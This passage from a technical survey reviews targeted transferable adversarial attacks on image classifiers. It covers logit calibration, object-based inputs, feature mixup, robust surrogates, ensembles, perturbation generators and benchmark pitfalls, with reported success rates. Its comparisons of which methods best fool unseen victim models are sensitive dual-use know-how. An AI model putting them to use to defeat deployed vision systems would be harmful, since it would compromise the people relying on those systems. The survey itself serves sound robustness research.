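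These attacks used cross-entropy without calibration, and both data sets have only ten classes, so the results do not show whether calibration could offset some of the harm from label smoothing. But shrinking a trained network's logits should do little damage to the attack, so the large drop in transfer must come mainly from a change in what the network learned. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports a separate experiment that transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary classifier to a label-smoothed one, which remained vulnerable to them. The paper infers that smoothing changes the gradient's direction.

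Softer labels can also improve transfer. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) reports better transfer from surrogates trained on another network's probabilities. These probabilities contain what the paper calls dark knowledge. For example, they can show that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than a truck, whereas label smoothing gives dog and truck the same probability. Standard image mixing reduced transfer in these experiments too, but mixing images and labeling them with the other network's probabilities improved it further. This fits the idea that a good surrogate has useful information about the competing classes, which a moderate temperature could help the attack use.

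These findings also affect comparisons with older work. Wang and colleagues recommend torchvision's updated ResNet weights for reliable evaluation because the newer networks were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. The new weights may not make better surrogates, however, since stronger augmentation mostly made surrogates worse in the experiments of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. New weights can also change the size of the logits, so a temperature of 5 that worked well on an older ResNet-50 may be wrong for a newer one.

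### Separating cause from correlation

The evidence that wider margins cause better transfer comes mainly from comparing losses. Attacks using losses that produced wider margins on ResNet-50 also tended to transfer more often, but those losses pushed the image in different directions too and may have weighted early and late gradients differently. Weng and colleagues compared the losses after equal numbers of iterations, which does not separate the effect of the margin from these other differences.

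A better test would stop each attack when the target logit exceeds the highest other logit by a chosen margin, measured in standard deviations of the surrogate's logits. If the margin is the cause, images with equal margins should transfer equally often, whichever loss produced them. If images made with $T=5$ still transfer more often than those made with plain cross-entropy, the direction in which the loss pushes the image must affect transfer independently of the margin.

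Comparing different images under one loss would be less reliable, because some images and target classes are easier to attack than others on every model. An easy pair could have both a wide margin and a high chance of transfer without one causing the other. Researchers could avoid this problem by repeating the attack on the same image and target. The random resizing makes each result different, so they could check whether attempts with wider margins transfer more often.

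An experiment could isolate the effect of gradient size by using the direction from $T=5$ at every iteration but rescaling each gradient to the length it would have had at $T=1$. If an attack that adds up raw gradients loses its advantage after this change, calibration was helping by giving later gradients more weight. If it keeps the advantage, the improvement comes from how the attack weights the competing classes relative to one another.

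## What else decides targeted transfer: inputs, features, surrogate models and generators

The loss determines how an attack uses a surrogate's gradients. Those gradients also depend on the image fed to the surrogate, the layer the attack targets and how the surrogate was trained. Changing one of these has often raised the targeted success rate of a logit-loss attack by around 20 points, whereas logit calibration has usually added three to six points. Calibration still helps in most combinations with the other methods, and it makes a large difference when training networks that generate perturbations.

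### Varying the image the surrogate receives

Random resizing (DI) makes it harder for a perturbation to depend on exact pixel positions. Object-based diverse input, a 2022 method, changes the image far more. In each iteration, it renders the current image on the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object, such as a pillow or a book, and feeds the resulting picture to the surrogate. It then backpropagates through the rendering to find how each pixel of the flat image affects the loss. A pattern that works in only one position does little to lower the loss over many such pictures, so the attack favours patterns that still work when bent or moved.

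Weng and colleagues tested this method in their 2024 experiments, using the logit loss and a ResNet-50 surrogate. The average targeted success rate on nine other convolutional networks was 30.9% with ordinary random resizing and 66.0% with object-based inputs. On five transformers, the average rose from 1.4% to 20.4%.

An attacker can also add the same perturbation to different images. A universal perturbation produces the target class on almost any image. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether more universal perturbations also transfer better between models. They computed one targeted perturbation per image on DenseNet-121, added it to all the other images, and counted how often DenseNet-121 predicted the target class. Every perturbation was more universal when the attack used MI, DI and TI than when it used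 plain I-FGSM, and these additions are also known to improve transfer.

This comparison covers only two attacks, so it cannot show that universality causes transfer. But the 2020 experiment by Zhao and colleagues with plain grey images suggests the two are linked, since the logit loss also produced the more universal perturbations.

To make a perturbation more universal without using other photographs, Wei and colleagues crop a random part of the original image in each iteration and enlarge it to full size. They then add the whole perturbation to this enlarged crop, written $c(x)$, and minimise

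$$L(f_s(x+\delta),t) + L(f_s(c(x)+\delta),t) - \lambda\cos\big(\phi_l(x+\delta),\,\phi_l(c(x)+\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\phi_l$ gives the surrogate's features at an intermediate layer $l$. The first two terms push both versions of the image towards the target class. The last term rewards similar features in the two versions, which favours a perturbation strong enough to outweigh the differences between their backgrounds.

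Zeng, Cui and colleagues, in *Everywhere Attack* (2025), later tested this method on four victims with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It averaged 42.2%, compared with 38.6% for the logit loss alone. Their own method gained more, and starts from a different explanation of why targeted attacks fail. They applied Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a class's score, to an adversarial image computed on VGG-16 with "marmoset" as the target. VGG-16's marmoset score depended mainly on one area of the image. The scores of three victims depended on quite different areas, and the attack failed on all three.

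Since the attacker cannot know which area of the image the victim model will rely on, Zeng and colleagues try to put features of the target class everywhere. They divide the image into a grid of 16 blocks and pick nine at random in each iteration. For each chosen block, they make an extra image that shows only that block, surrounded by a flat average colour. They compute the loss on these nine images and the full image. Each block must therefore produce the target class by itself, so the finished perturbation tends to contain many small sets of target features.

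After 200 iterations, this raised the average success of the logit loss from 38.6% to 49.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 7.7% to 15.2% with VGG-16. Cross-entropy gained more with VGG-16, rising from 0.2% to 10.2%. However, the attack processes ten images per iteration instead of one, so it takes more computation for the same number of iterations.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much of the area important to the victim was covered by the area important to the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the victim, average coverage over 200 images rose from 0.378 to 0.645. But coverage rises whenever the surrogate's area gets larger, and would reach 1 if that area covered the whole image. The measurement confirms that the method spreads the attack out, but it is weaker evidence that mismatched areas caused the earlier failures.

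Researchers chose the transformations in all these methods by hand. L2T, which did well in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, learns which transformations to combine. Jiang and colleagues found that the content of the image also affects targeted transfer. They added carriers of the target class to the image, which changes it far more than a normal perturbation budget allows.

### Changing the surrogate's features

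Clean feature mixup, a 2023 method, stores the features that unaltered images produce in the surrogate's layers. During the attack, it randomly blends some of these into the adversarial image's features, in a different proportion for each channel of a layer. The stored features contain evidence for other classes, so the perturbation has to produce the target class despite that evidence.

In the 2024 experiments by Weng and colleagues, feature mixup raised average success on the nine other convolutional networks from 44.0% to 72.0% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The baseline was the variant of random resizing that returns the image to its original size. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no loss or combination of losses had exceeded 3.5% in 2023, but feature mixup with the logit loss reached 22.9% on VGG-16, 26.2% on ResNet-50 and 39.1% on DenseNet-121. The choice of loss therefore cannot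 have been the main obstacle with this surrogate.

Feature mixup needs a batch of other images but no training. On CIFAR-10, it raised average success from 57.6% to 89.3% and increased the time per image only from 0.50 to 0.55 seconds. Computing gradients on several scaled copies of the image took 2.46 seconds per image and reached only 64.1%.

Weng and colleagues proposed a truncated version that removes part of the stored features before mixing. For one image, a layer's features form a matrix $X$ with a row for each channel and a column for each position. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

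$$X = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The truncated version mixes in $X'$, which lacks the largest pattern. Earlier work had found that this pattern contributes most to the surrogate's prediction, so Weng and colleagues expected $X'$ to be less specific to the surrogate.

With the logit loss and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, truncation raised average success over the nine victims only slightly, from 72.0% to 72.9%. In another test, strengthening the largest pattern instead of removing it lowered average success on ten convolutional networks, including the surrogate, from 80.6% to 77.7%, which supports the explanation. But with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, strengthening the pattern worked slightly better than removing it on five transformers and a robust ResNet-50 (25.7% against 24.8%).

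#### Fine-tuning a finished example

Another group of methods takes a finished adversarial example and improves it with a few iterations aimed at an intermediate layer. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, first measure how strongly each feature in that layer raises the target class's logit. They average this derivative over many copies of the image with random patches masked out, to reduce the influence of details specific to the surrogate. They do the same for the true class $y$ on the original image and combine the two:

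$$\bar\Delta = \bar\Delta^{x',t} - \beta\,\bar\Delta^{x,y}$$

The attack then changes the image so that its features move in the direction $\bar\Delta$. This strengthens features that support the target class and weakens those that support the true class.

Earlier fine-tuning kept only the last image. Zeng and colleagues noticed that successive images tended to circle the edge of a low-loss region, so they average these images, giving later ones more weight. They expect the average to lie nearer the centre of the region and to depend less on the exact position of the surrogate's boundaries. The method uses 160 ordinary iterations and then ten for fine-tuning, after a short warm-up. The table compares it with 200 ordinary iterations and with the earlier form of fine-tuning.

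| Surrogate → victim | Loss | No fine-tuning | Earlier fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 11.3% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Logit loss | 37.1% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 30.5% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | Logit loss | 61.9% | 64.1% | 69.3% |

The new method also masks whole patches instead of single pixels and smooths the derivatives, so averaging accounts for only part of the gain in the last column.

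Fine-tuning greatly reduces the difference between the two losses. On the first pair, it cut the logit loss's lead over cross-entropy from 26 points to three. This makes sense because fine-tuning follows the derivative of the target's logit, whichever loss produced the starting image. An attack that begins with cross-entropy therefore gets some of the benefit of the logit loss in its last few iterations.

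### Choosing and combining surrogates

All the methods so far try to keep an attack from relying on the surrogate's peculiarities. An attacker can also choose a surrogate with fewer peculiarities. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that a slightly robust classifier makes a much better surrogate than an ordinary one.

They compared versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of different sizes, measured as the length of the whole perturbation vector with pixel values between 0 and 1. A length of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.07 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks used the usual budget of 16.

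The victim models included eight convolutional networks, the vision transformer ViT, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with short descriptions. The table shows targeted success rates after 300 iterations.

| Loss | Length of training perturbations | Eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
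| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Logit loss | None | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit loss | 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Logit loss | 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

With the logit loss, training the surrogate at length 0.1 raised average success on the convolutional networks by 29 points, about as much as switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss did with an ordinary ResNet-50. The effect on ViT mattered even more in practice, because attacks from the ordinary surrogate almost never succeeded on it.

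In the table, the best loss also depends on the surrogate. Cross-entropy did much worse than the logit loss on an ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly better on the version trained at length 1, at least against convolutional networks. One possible reason, which Springer and colleagues did not test, is that adversarial training makes the surrogate less confident, so cross-entropy saturates later and its gradient is spread over more classes. The 2024 calibration experiments used a surrogate trained at length 0.1, so they do not show whether calibration would help with more robust surrogates.

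#### Why a little robustness helps

Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to an overlap in features. To test this, they ran an attack that targeted another image's features instead of a class. They chose ten images as targets and altered 990 others until the surrogate's last features before the logits resembled those of a target image. They then measured the cosine similarity between a victim model's features for each altered image and for its target image.

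With VGG-16 as the victim, the similarity was 0.333 for the ordinary surrogate, 0.528 for the one trained at length 0.1 and 0.333 for the one trained at length 5. With ViT as the victim, the values were 0.066, 0.195 and 0.086. The absolute values are hard to interpret because some networks may give unrelated images similar features, but the changes across surrogates follow the changes in attack success quite closely. Similarity and attack success both peaked at low levels of robustness for most convolutional victims and at somewhat higher levels for transformers.

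On this account, an ordinary network relies partly on features that few other networks share, so it can be fooled by patterns that have little effect on others. Slight adversarial training removes some of these features. Stronger training also removes fragile features that ordinary victims do use, so an attack on such a surrogate is not optimized to change them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2023, in which robustness makes the surrogate smoother but eventually makes its gradients less similar to the victim's.

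Zhao and colleagues claim that targeted transfer depends on robust features. The peak suggests that a targeted attack on an ordinary victim also benefits from less robust features. The most robust surrogates are not the best, though we would expect them to be if transfer depended on robust features alone.

#### When random resizing hurts

A robust surrogate may need different input transformations from an ordinary one. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested untargeted attacks on four ImageNet victim models, with and without random resizing. Resizing raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one.

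Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts the gradient away from the one for the original image, but that averaging over random sizes also removes noise. A robust surrogate's gradients contain little noise, so resizing would shift them without much benefit. Jiang and Chen present this only as a candidate explanation, since their simplified model did not describe the measured gradients well.

It is not clear how far this applies to targeted attacks. Their surrogates had trained on perturbations limited at each pixel, rather than on the very short ones that Springer and colleagues found best, and their attacks ran for only ten iterations, which is few for a targeted attack. In the 2024 experiments by Weng and colleagues, replacing random resizing with object-based inputs raised success by an average of nine points for a slightly robust ResNet-50, compared with 35 for an ordinary one. On VGG-16,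 the change lowered success from 65.3% to 62.0%. Every attack in that study used some random transformation, so the study cannot show whether using none would have been better.

#### Using several surrogates

An ensemble attack averages the loss over several surrogates, usually with equal weights. With three surrogates, a pixel change that lowers the loss on only one reduces the average a third as much as a change that lowers it by the same amount on all three. The attack therefore favours changes that work on several models, which are more likely to work on another model.

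Using an ensemble of surrogates can make even a weak loss effective. In the 2020 tests by Zhao and colleagues, 100 iterations of cross-entropy reached 87.7% success with an ensemble, compared with 39.4% from ResNet-50 alone to DenseNet-121. The victim models differed, so these figures do not directly measure the ensemble's effect, but they suggest that cross-entropy's weakness comes partly from relying on a single surrogate. If cross-entropy pushes against competing classes that one surrogate happens to rank highly, averaging over several surrogates should cancel some of that effect.

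To use an ensemble, the attacker must have several suitable models and compute gradients on each in every iteration. Suitable models are easy to find for ImageNet but may not be for a specialised task. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to do better still, but lacked the computing resources to test them.

### Training a generator

The attacks described so far optimise each image separately. A generator is a network that learns to produce perturbations for a target class and can then perturb a new image in a single pass. Transferable targeted perturbation (TTP), from 2021, trains a generator to give altered images the same distribution of features on the surrogate as real images of the target class. A second term in its loss compares how the images in each group relate to their neighbours.

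This approach needs much more preparation than the others. TTP requires a large set of training images, real images of the target class, and a separate generator for each combination of surrogate and target class. Covering the four surrogates and 1,000 ImageNet classes in the standard tests would require 4,000 generators. A conditional generator can cover several classes, but its limited capacity restricts how many (Zeng et al., 2025). Researchers therefore usually test generators on only ten target classes.

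It is unclear whether the extra training always improves transfer. In the 2024 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, TTP averaged 64.9% on three victim models with a budget of 16, against 59.1% for the logit loss followed by fine-tuning. Its lead came almost entirely from Inception-v3, where it reached 39.8% against 23.2%; on the other two models, the attacks were within a percentage point of each other. With a budget of 8, TTP fell to 29.5%, just below the fine-tuned attack's 30.6%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the generator's reliance on recognisable patterns from the target class, which are harder to fit into a small budget.

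*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2023), or M3D, gives a theorem that bounds the attack's error on an unseen victim mainly by its error on the surrogate and the largest disagreement among possible surrogates. M3D therefore trains two surrogates to disagree as much as possible about the generated images while still classifying ordinary images correctly, and trains the generator to remove that disagreement.

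The argument for wider margins requires a bound on how much the surrogate and victim disagree, but calibration doesn't enforce one. M3D's training does aim to reduce disagreement between surrogates, but the bound is useful only if that disagreement is a good predictor of how much the surrogates disagree with the victim.

### What calibration adds to these methods

Outside the standard attack, calibration has its largest reported effect in generator training. In 2023, Weng and colleagues kept TTP's training procedure but replaced its loss with cross-entropy. They trained generators for ten target classes on 50,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and tested them on almost 50,000 other images.

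| Loss for training the generator | Average including the surrogate | Average over four victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.20% | 75.97% |
| TTP's own loss | 83.12% | 79.65% |
| Cross-entropy with $T=5$ | 91.98% | 90.18% |

Dividing the logits by 5 turned a loss that did worse than TTP's into one that did much better, and it removed the need for images of the target class. When Weng and colleagues trained the generators on paintings instead of photographs, $T=5$ still averaged 89.70% with the surrogate included, compared with 81.33% for TTP. The improvement was about as large on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 as on the other two victims, which were closely related to the surrogate.

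The vanishing-gradient explanation is more convincing for a generator than for an ordinary attack. A generator learns from gradients averaged over many images. With plain cross-entropy, an image that the surrogate already assigns to the target class contributes almost nothing to this average, because its gradient contains the factor $1-p_t$. The generator therefore learns mainly from the images on which it still fails. With $T=5$, images on which the attack already succeeds continue to contribute, so the generator keeps learning to strengthen the attack on them. An optimiser that rescales the average gradient cannot correct how much each image contributes to it. Temperature also changes the direction of the gradient, as in an ordinary attack, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

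#### Calibration in attacks on single images

The gains are smaller in attacks that optimise each image. The table shows results from Weng and colleagues' 2024 experiments, averaged over the same sixteen networks. All the attacks used MI and TI. The first row shows an attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 with random resizing, and the next four rows each show that attack with one change.

| Attack | Logit loss | Normalised loss |
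|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, random resizing | 34.8% | 37.7% |
| Scaled copies of the input added | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Object-based inputs instead of resizing | 53.7% | 56.6% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 as surrogate | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Clean feature mixup added | 58.2% | 62.4% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 and feature mixup | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Changing the inputs, surrogate or features raises the average in the first row by between 13 and 23 points, while the normalised loss raises it by three points. The averages again include the surrogate, but this barely affects the comparison.

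The comparison understates the importance of the loss because it starts from the logit loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss had already improved targeted transfer about as much as these other changes, and calibrating the loss adds only a small further gain.

The normalised loss keeps this small gain in most combinations. It adds about as much to feature mixup and object-based inputs as it does to the basic attack, so its effect must differ from theirs. With scaled inputs, however, it slightly lowers success. It also doesn't help when Inception-v3 is the surrogate. With feature mixup, average success from that model was 27.8% with the logit loss and 27.9% with the normalised loss.

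The 2023 tests with object-based inputs gave similar results for the older calibrations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Weng and colleagues reported average success rates of 53.4% for the logit loss, 55.5% for $T=5$ and 57.2% for the margin form. These averages include two adversarially trained victims on which every version succeeded less than 2% of the time. Without those two, the averages are 68.3%, 71.1% and 73.2%, so the margin form adds about five points over the logit loss.

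With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the better loss depended on the inputs. Under ordinary random resizing, $T=5$ did worse than the logit loss, but with object-based inputs it averaged 41.9% over nine victims, compared with 37.7% for the logit loss. A temperature that works badly for a surrogate may therefore do so only with certain kinds of input. One possible explanation is that rendering the image on an object keeps the surrogate less certain of the target class, so a lower temperature is enough to avoid saturation.

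Zeng and colleagues (2025) used calibrated losses from the 2023 paper as baselines. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the calibrated loss beat the logit loss by 1.3 points on average, and by 1.6 points when both used the everywhere scheme. The scheme added about 11 points to either loss. With VGG-16, the calibrated loss was slightly behind the logit loss both with and without the scheme.

In their 2024 results, after fine-tuning with averaging, the calibrated loss is ahead by about two points on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three with DenseNet-121, but three points behind with Inception-v3.

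Calibration also helped when Weng and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ensemble of three networks and tested them on a fourth with a different architecture. Both $T=5$ and the margin form outperformed the logit loss. A single temperature is unlikely to suit all three surrogates equally well, because their logit scales differ. None of these experiments compares a shared temperature with a separate one for each surrogate, so they don't show how much of the possible gain a shared temperature misses.

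## How targeted attacks are compared, and where comparisons mislead

Logit calibration usually adds three to six percentage points to a targeted success rate, a gain small enough that the details of the test matter. But in Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, the calibrated loss averaged 14.5% and the plain logit loss 14.8%. Whether this counts against calibration depends on which results the averages include and which surrogate model was used.

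### The usual test

Most experiments on targeted transfer use the same 1,000 images, from the development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They resemble ImageNet photographs, carry ImageNet labels and measure 299 by 299 pixels. Each image also has an assigned target class, so everyone who uses the set attempts the same 1,000 changes of label. Attacks usually have a perturbation budget of 16 and run for 300 iterations, as in the 2020 tests by Zhao and colleagues.

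With 1,000 images, a success rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of images alone. Weng and colleagues reported five-run averages in 2023, which reduce the variation from random resizing but not this error, because every run uses the same images. Comparing two attacks on the same images is somewhat more precise, because an image that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other.

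Papers that use the shared settings can still differ in other details. Wang and colleagues shrank the images to 224 by 224 and used a step size of 1.6, while Zhao and colleagues used 299 by 299 and a step size of 2. More importantly, two ResNet-50s can be very different surrogates if they were trained differently, because the name specifies only the architecture.

### What counts as a success

The standard targeted success rate counts every adversarial example, including those that fail on the surrogate. The alternative is to count only the examples that already fool the surrogate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines targeted transfer as the conditional probability

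$$P\big[f_v(x') = t \;\big|\; f_s(x) = f_v(x) = y,\; f_s(x') = t\big]$$

One way to measure transfer is to take only the images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that the surrogate assigns to the target class after it, then count how many of those the victim also assigns to the target class. Without these conditions, the rate also depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, which makes it a less direct measure of transfer.

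The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 images, all of which both models first classify correctly, with these invented results:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target class on the surrogate | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reach it on the victim | 300 | 250 |
| Reach it on both | 300 | 240 |
| Success rate over all images | 30% | 25% |
| Success rate over images that fool the surrogate | 30% | 48% |

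A is the better choice for someone who has to alter one particular photograph. An attacker with many photographs can check each result on the surrogate and discard the failures. B then succeeds on 48 of every 100 submitted images, compared with 30 for A.

The conditional rate can also mislead, because the 48% and 30% are measured on different sets of images. The 500 images on which B fools the surrogate may be the easiest ones, and A might also do well on them. A fairer comparison would use only the images on which both attacks fool the surrogate.

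A targeted attack can also look better or worse depending on whether the measure counts any wrong label or only the target. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports both figures for a family of attacks that push an image's intermediate features towards those typical of the target class. One variant also pushes the features away from those of the true class, while another instead rewards any large change in the features. When the attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the first variant made DenseNet-121 misclassify 87.3% of images and the second 82.6%, but the second reached the target class more often (24.3% against 15.9%). The same reversal occurred on all four pairs of models in the 1,000-class test, so an attack that is better at removing the true label is not necessarily better at producing the target.

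Inkawhich and colleagues counted only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack. This matters a good deal for the untargeted success rate, because an image the victim already misclassified would otherwise count as a success. It should matter less for the targeted success rate, because a victim that misclassifies an image will seldom pick the assigned target by accident.

Other measures give partial credit, such as whether the target class is among the victim model's top $k$ predictions, or the target's rank, which Zhang and colleagues reported alongside the success rate. Rank is informative when successes are too rare to compare, as with plain I-FGSM, but an attack that moves the target class from 300th place to 20th still hasn't made the victim model predict it.

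### Conditions that hide or reverse a difference

Zhao and colleagues argued in 2020 that the tests then in use were so easy that they obscured differences between losses. Their main example was the common ensemble test, which uses five networks as surrogates to attack a sixth. The six were three ResNets and three networks of the Inception family, so every victim had two surrogates from its own family. In this test, three losses that differ greatly with a single surrogate performed almost equally. After 100 iterations, the logit loss had an average success rate of 88.1%, less than half a point ahead of cross-entropy and about four points ahead of Po+Trip. On ResNet-101, cross-entropy beat the logit loss by 93.2% to 91.4%.

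One proposed test uses an ensemble of source models that contains no architecture similar to the victim's. This is more realistic, because a real attacker seldom knows the victim's architecture. In this test the logit loss beat both other losses by a wide margin, and Po+Trip sometimes came last. Inception-v3 was still the hardest model to attack.

Their second proposal was to test low-ranked target classes as well as randomly chosen ones. Testing only second-ranked targets would have made cross-entropy look like the best loss.

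The perturbation budget can also change a ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit loss with the generator attack TTP on ten target classes at two budgets. The ensemble in the table contains four ResNets of different depths.

| Budget | Surrogate | Victim | TTP | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
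| 16 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 16 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

The generator looks better if a paper reports only the first two rows, and much worse if it reports only the last two. Zhao and colleagues removed the budget altogether and started from random noise. Po+Trip then beat the logit loss by 88.1% to 84.1% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, after losing by 18 points under the usual budget. The logit loss stayed ahead on VGG-16.

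### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran a large number of published attacks in one framework. They sort attacks into six categories: those that change the gradient calculation, the input, the objective function, the surrogate model, or the number of surrogates, and those that use a trained generator. Their targeted tests cover every category except gradient calculation and changes to a single surrogate. They also include several attacks designed for untargeted use, to see how well those work with a target class.

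Except in the ensemble tests, the surrogate is a ResNet-50 unless otherwise stated. The undefended victims are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The tests also include five defences. Each published average therefore covers thirteen results, including one for the surrogate itself and five for defences. Four of the five defences stop most targeted attacks almost completely.

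The table lists these averages next to the mean over the seven undefended victim models. L2T, BSR, DeCoWA and OPS are input transformations from the literature on untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Surrogate | Seven undefended victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere scheme | 99.8% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| BSR | 100.0% | 27.0% | 23.6% |
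| DeCoWA | 100.0% | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| Object-based inputs | 98.8% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Calibrated loss ("Logit Margin") | 56.5% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning in feature space | 97.3% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| Self-universality | 100.0% | 5.4% | 10.8% |

Attacks with similar published averages can perform very differently on the victims. OPS and clean feature mixup have the same average, although feature mixup succeeds twice as often on the undefended victims. OPS makes up the difference on the four defences that stop most other attacks. Po+Trip's average of 11.6 is only three points below that of the logit loss, but 7.7 of those 11.6 points come from its perfect score on the surrogate. On the victims, the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often.

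The paper's discussion also conflicts with its results in one place. Wang and colleagues write that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat the untargeted ones, and that the everywhere scheme leads on nearly every model. In their results, L2T, an untargeted method, beats the everywhere scheme on all seven undefended victim models. The everywhere scheme is the best of the four targeted methods, but the other three average between 5% and 22%, while four of the five untargeted methods average 24% or more.

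Among the generators, M3D averaged 61.9% on the seven victim models and TTP averaged 36.6%. The third generator, which also takes an image of the target concept as input, averaged 28.7%.

The targeted ensemble averages may include results on the networks used to craft the attacks. The untargeted ensemble tests used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. If the targeted tests used the same four, only the transformer results measure transfer to unseen networks, and the top-ranked method changes. SASD-WS, which fine-tunes the surrogate to give it a flatter loss, has a slightly higher overall average than MBA, which samples many versions of a surrogate (42.2% against 40.5%), but MBA leads on the four transformers (40.7% against 38.0%). A plain equal-weight ensemble averaged 0.6% on the transformers, despite scoring near 99% on three of the four convolutional networks.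 Zhao and colleagues had described this distortion, in which an attack can succeed on networks inside the ensemble, or closely related to it, and almost always fail on others.

### Why calibration shows no gain there

On the undefended networks, the logit loss and the calibrated loss are never more than 1.7 points apart, with the logit loss ahead on four of the seven victims and the calibrated loss on three. In 2023, the calibrated losses beat the logit loss on VGG-16 by about four points, from a base of 62.4%. Chance could account for part of the missing gain, because the same proportional gain on the benchmark's 22.8% would be a little over one point, too small to detect reliably with 1,000 images. But the calibrated loss is also no better on average across the victims, which is a reason to look for another cause.

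It would help to know which calibration Wang and colleagues used for their "Logit Margin" attack. Their description lists the temperature, margin and angle forms together, and the row of results isn't labelled with a specific form. The forms behave very differently on some surrogates, as the 2023 results with VGG-16 showed.

It is also unclear which ResNet-50 weights were attacked. The benchmark recommends torchvision's updated weights, but its list of settings gives only the architecture. One clue is in the table, which compares the benchmark's logit-loss results with those of earlier experiments that also used a ResNet-50 surrogate.

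| Network tried | Earlier result | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | nearly always succeeds (2024) | 57.2% |
| VGG-16 | 62.7% (2020) | 22.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.4% (2020) | 19.4% |
| Transformers, on average | 1.4% on five (2024) | 10.8% on four |

Two of the four success rates fell and two rose. A change that merely weakened the attack should have lowered all four, so the mixed result suggests that the surrogate learned different features. The updated weights are the most obvious explanation, but the comparison also used different sets of transformers as victims, and the benchmark's smaller images may have made Inception-v3 easier to fool.

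It is also unclear whether the attack used random resizing. By default, the benchmark runs attacks that have a new objective with momentum alone, unless they change the optimisation procedure. Zhao and colleagues found in 2020 that momentum alone did little for targeted transfer. Leaving out resizing could therefore explain the fall on VGG-16, but it would make the higher rates on Inception-v3 and the transformers even harder to explain with the old weights. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their released framework for each attack's parameters, so these questions are best settled by checking its code.

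#### The failures on the surrogate

Both logit losses fail on more than 40% of images even on the surrogate, where an attacker has full access to the gradients. Po+Trip and several other attacks succeed on the same network every time, so the failures must come from how these two losses work on this network or from how the benchmark ran them.

The failures in the benchmark may occur because the true class's logit rises along with the target's. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* identified this weakness of the logit loss in 2023. For example, if an attack raises the target's logit from 2 to 12 while the true class's logit rises from 10 to 13, the loss improves by 10, but the surrogate still predicts the true class. Nobody has shown that this causes the failures, and the same loss almost always succeeded on the older ResNet-50.

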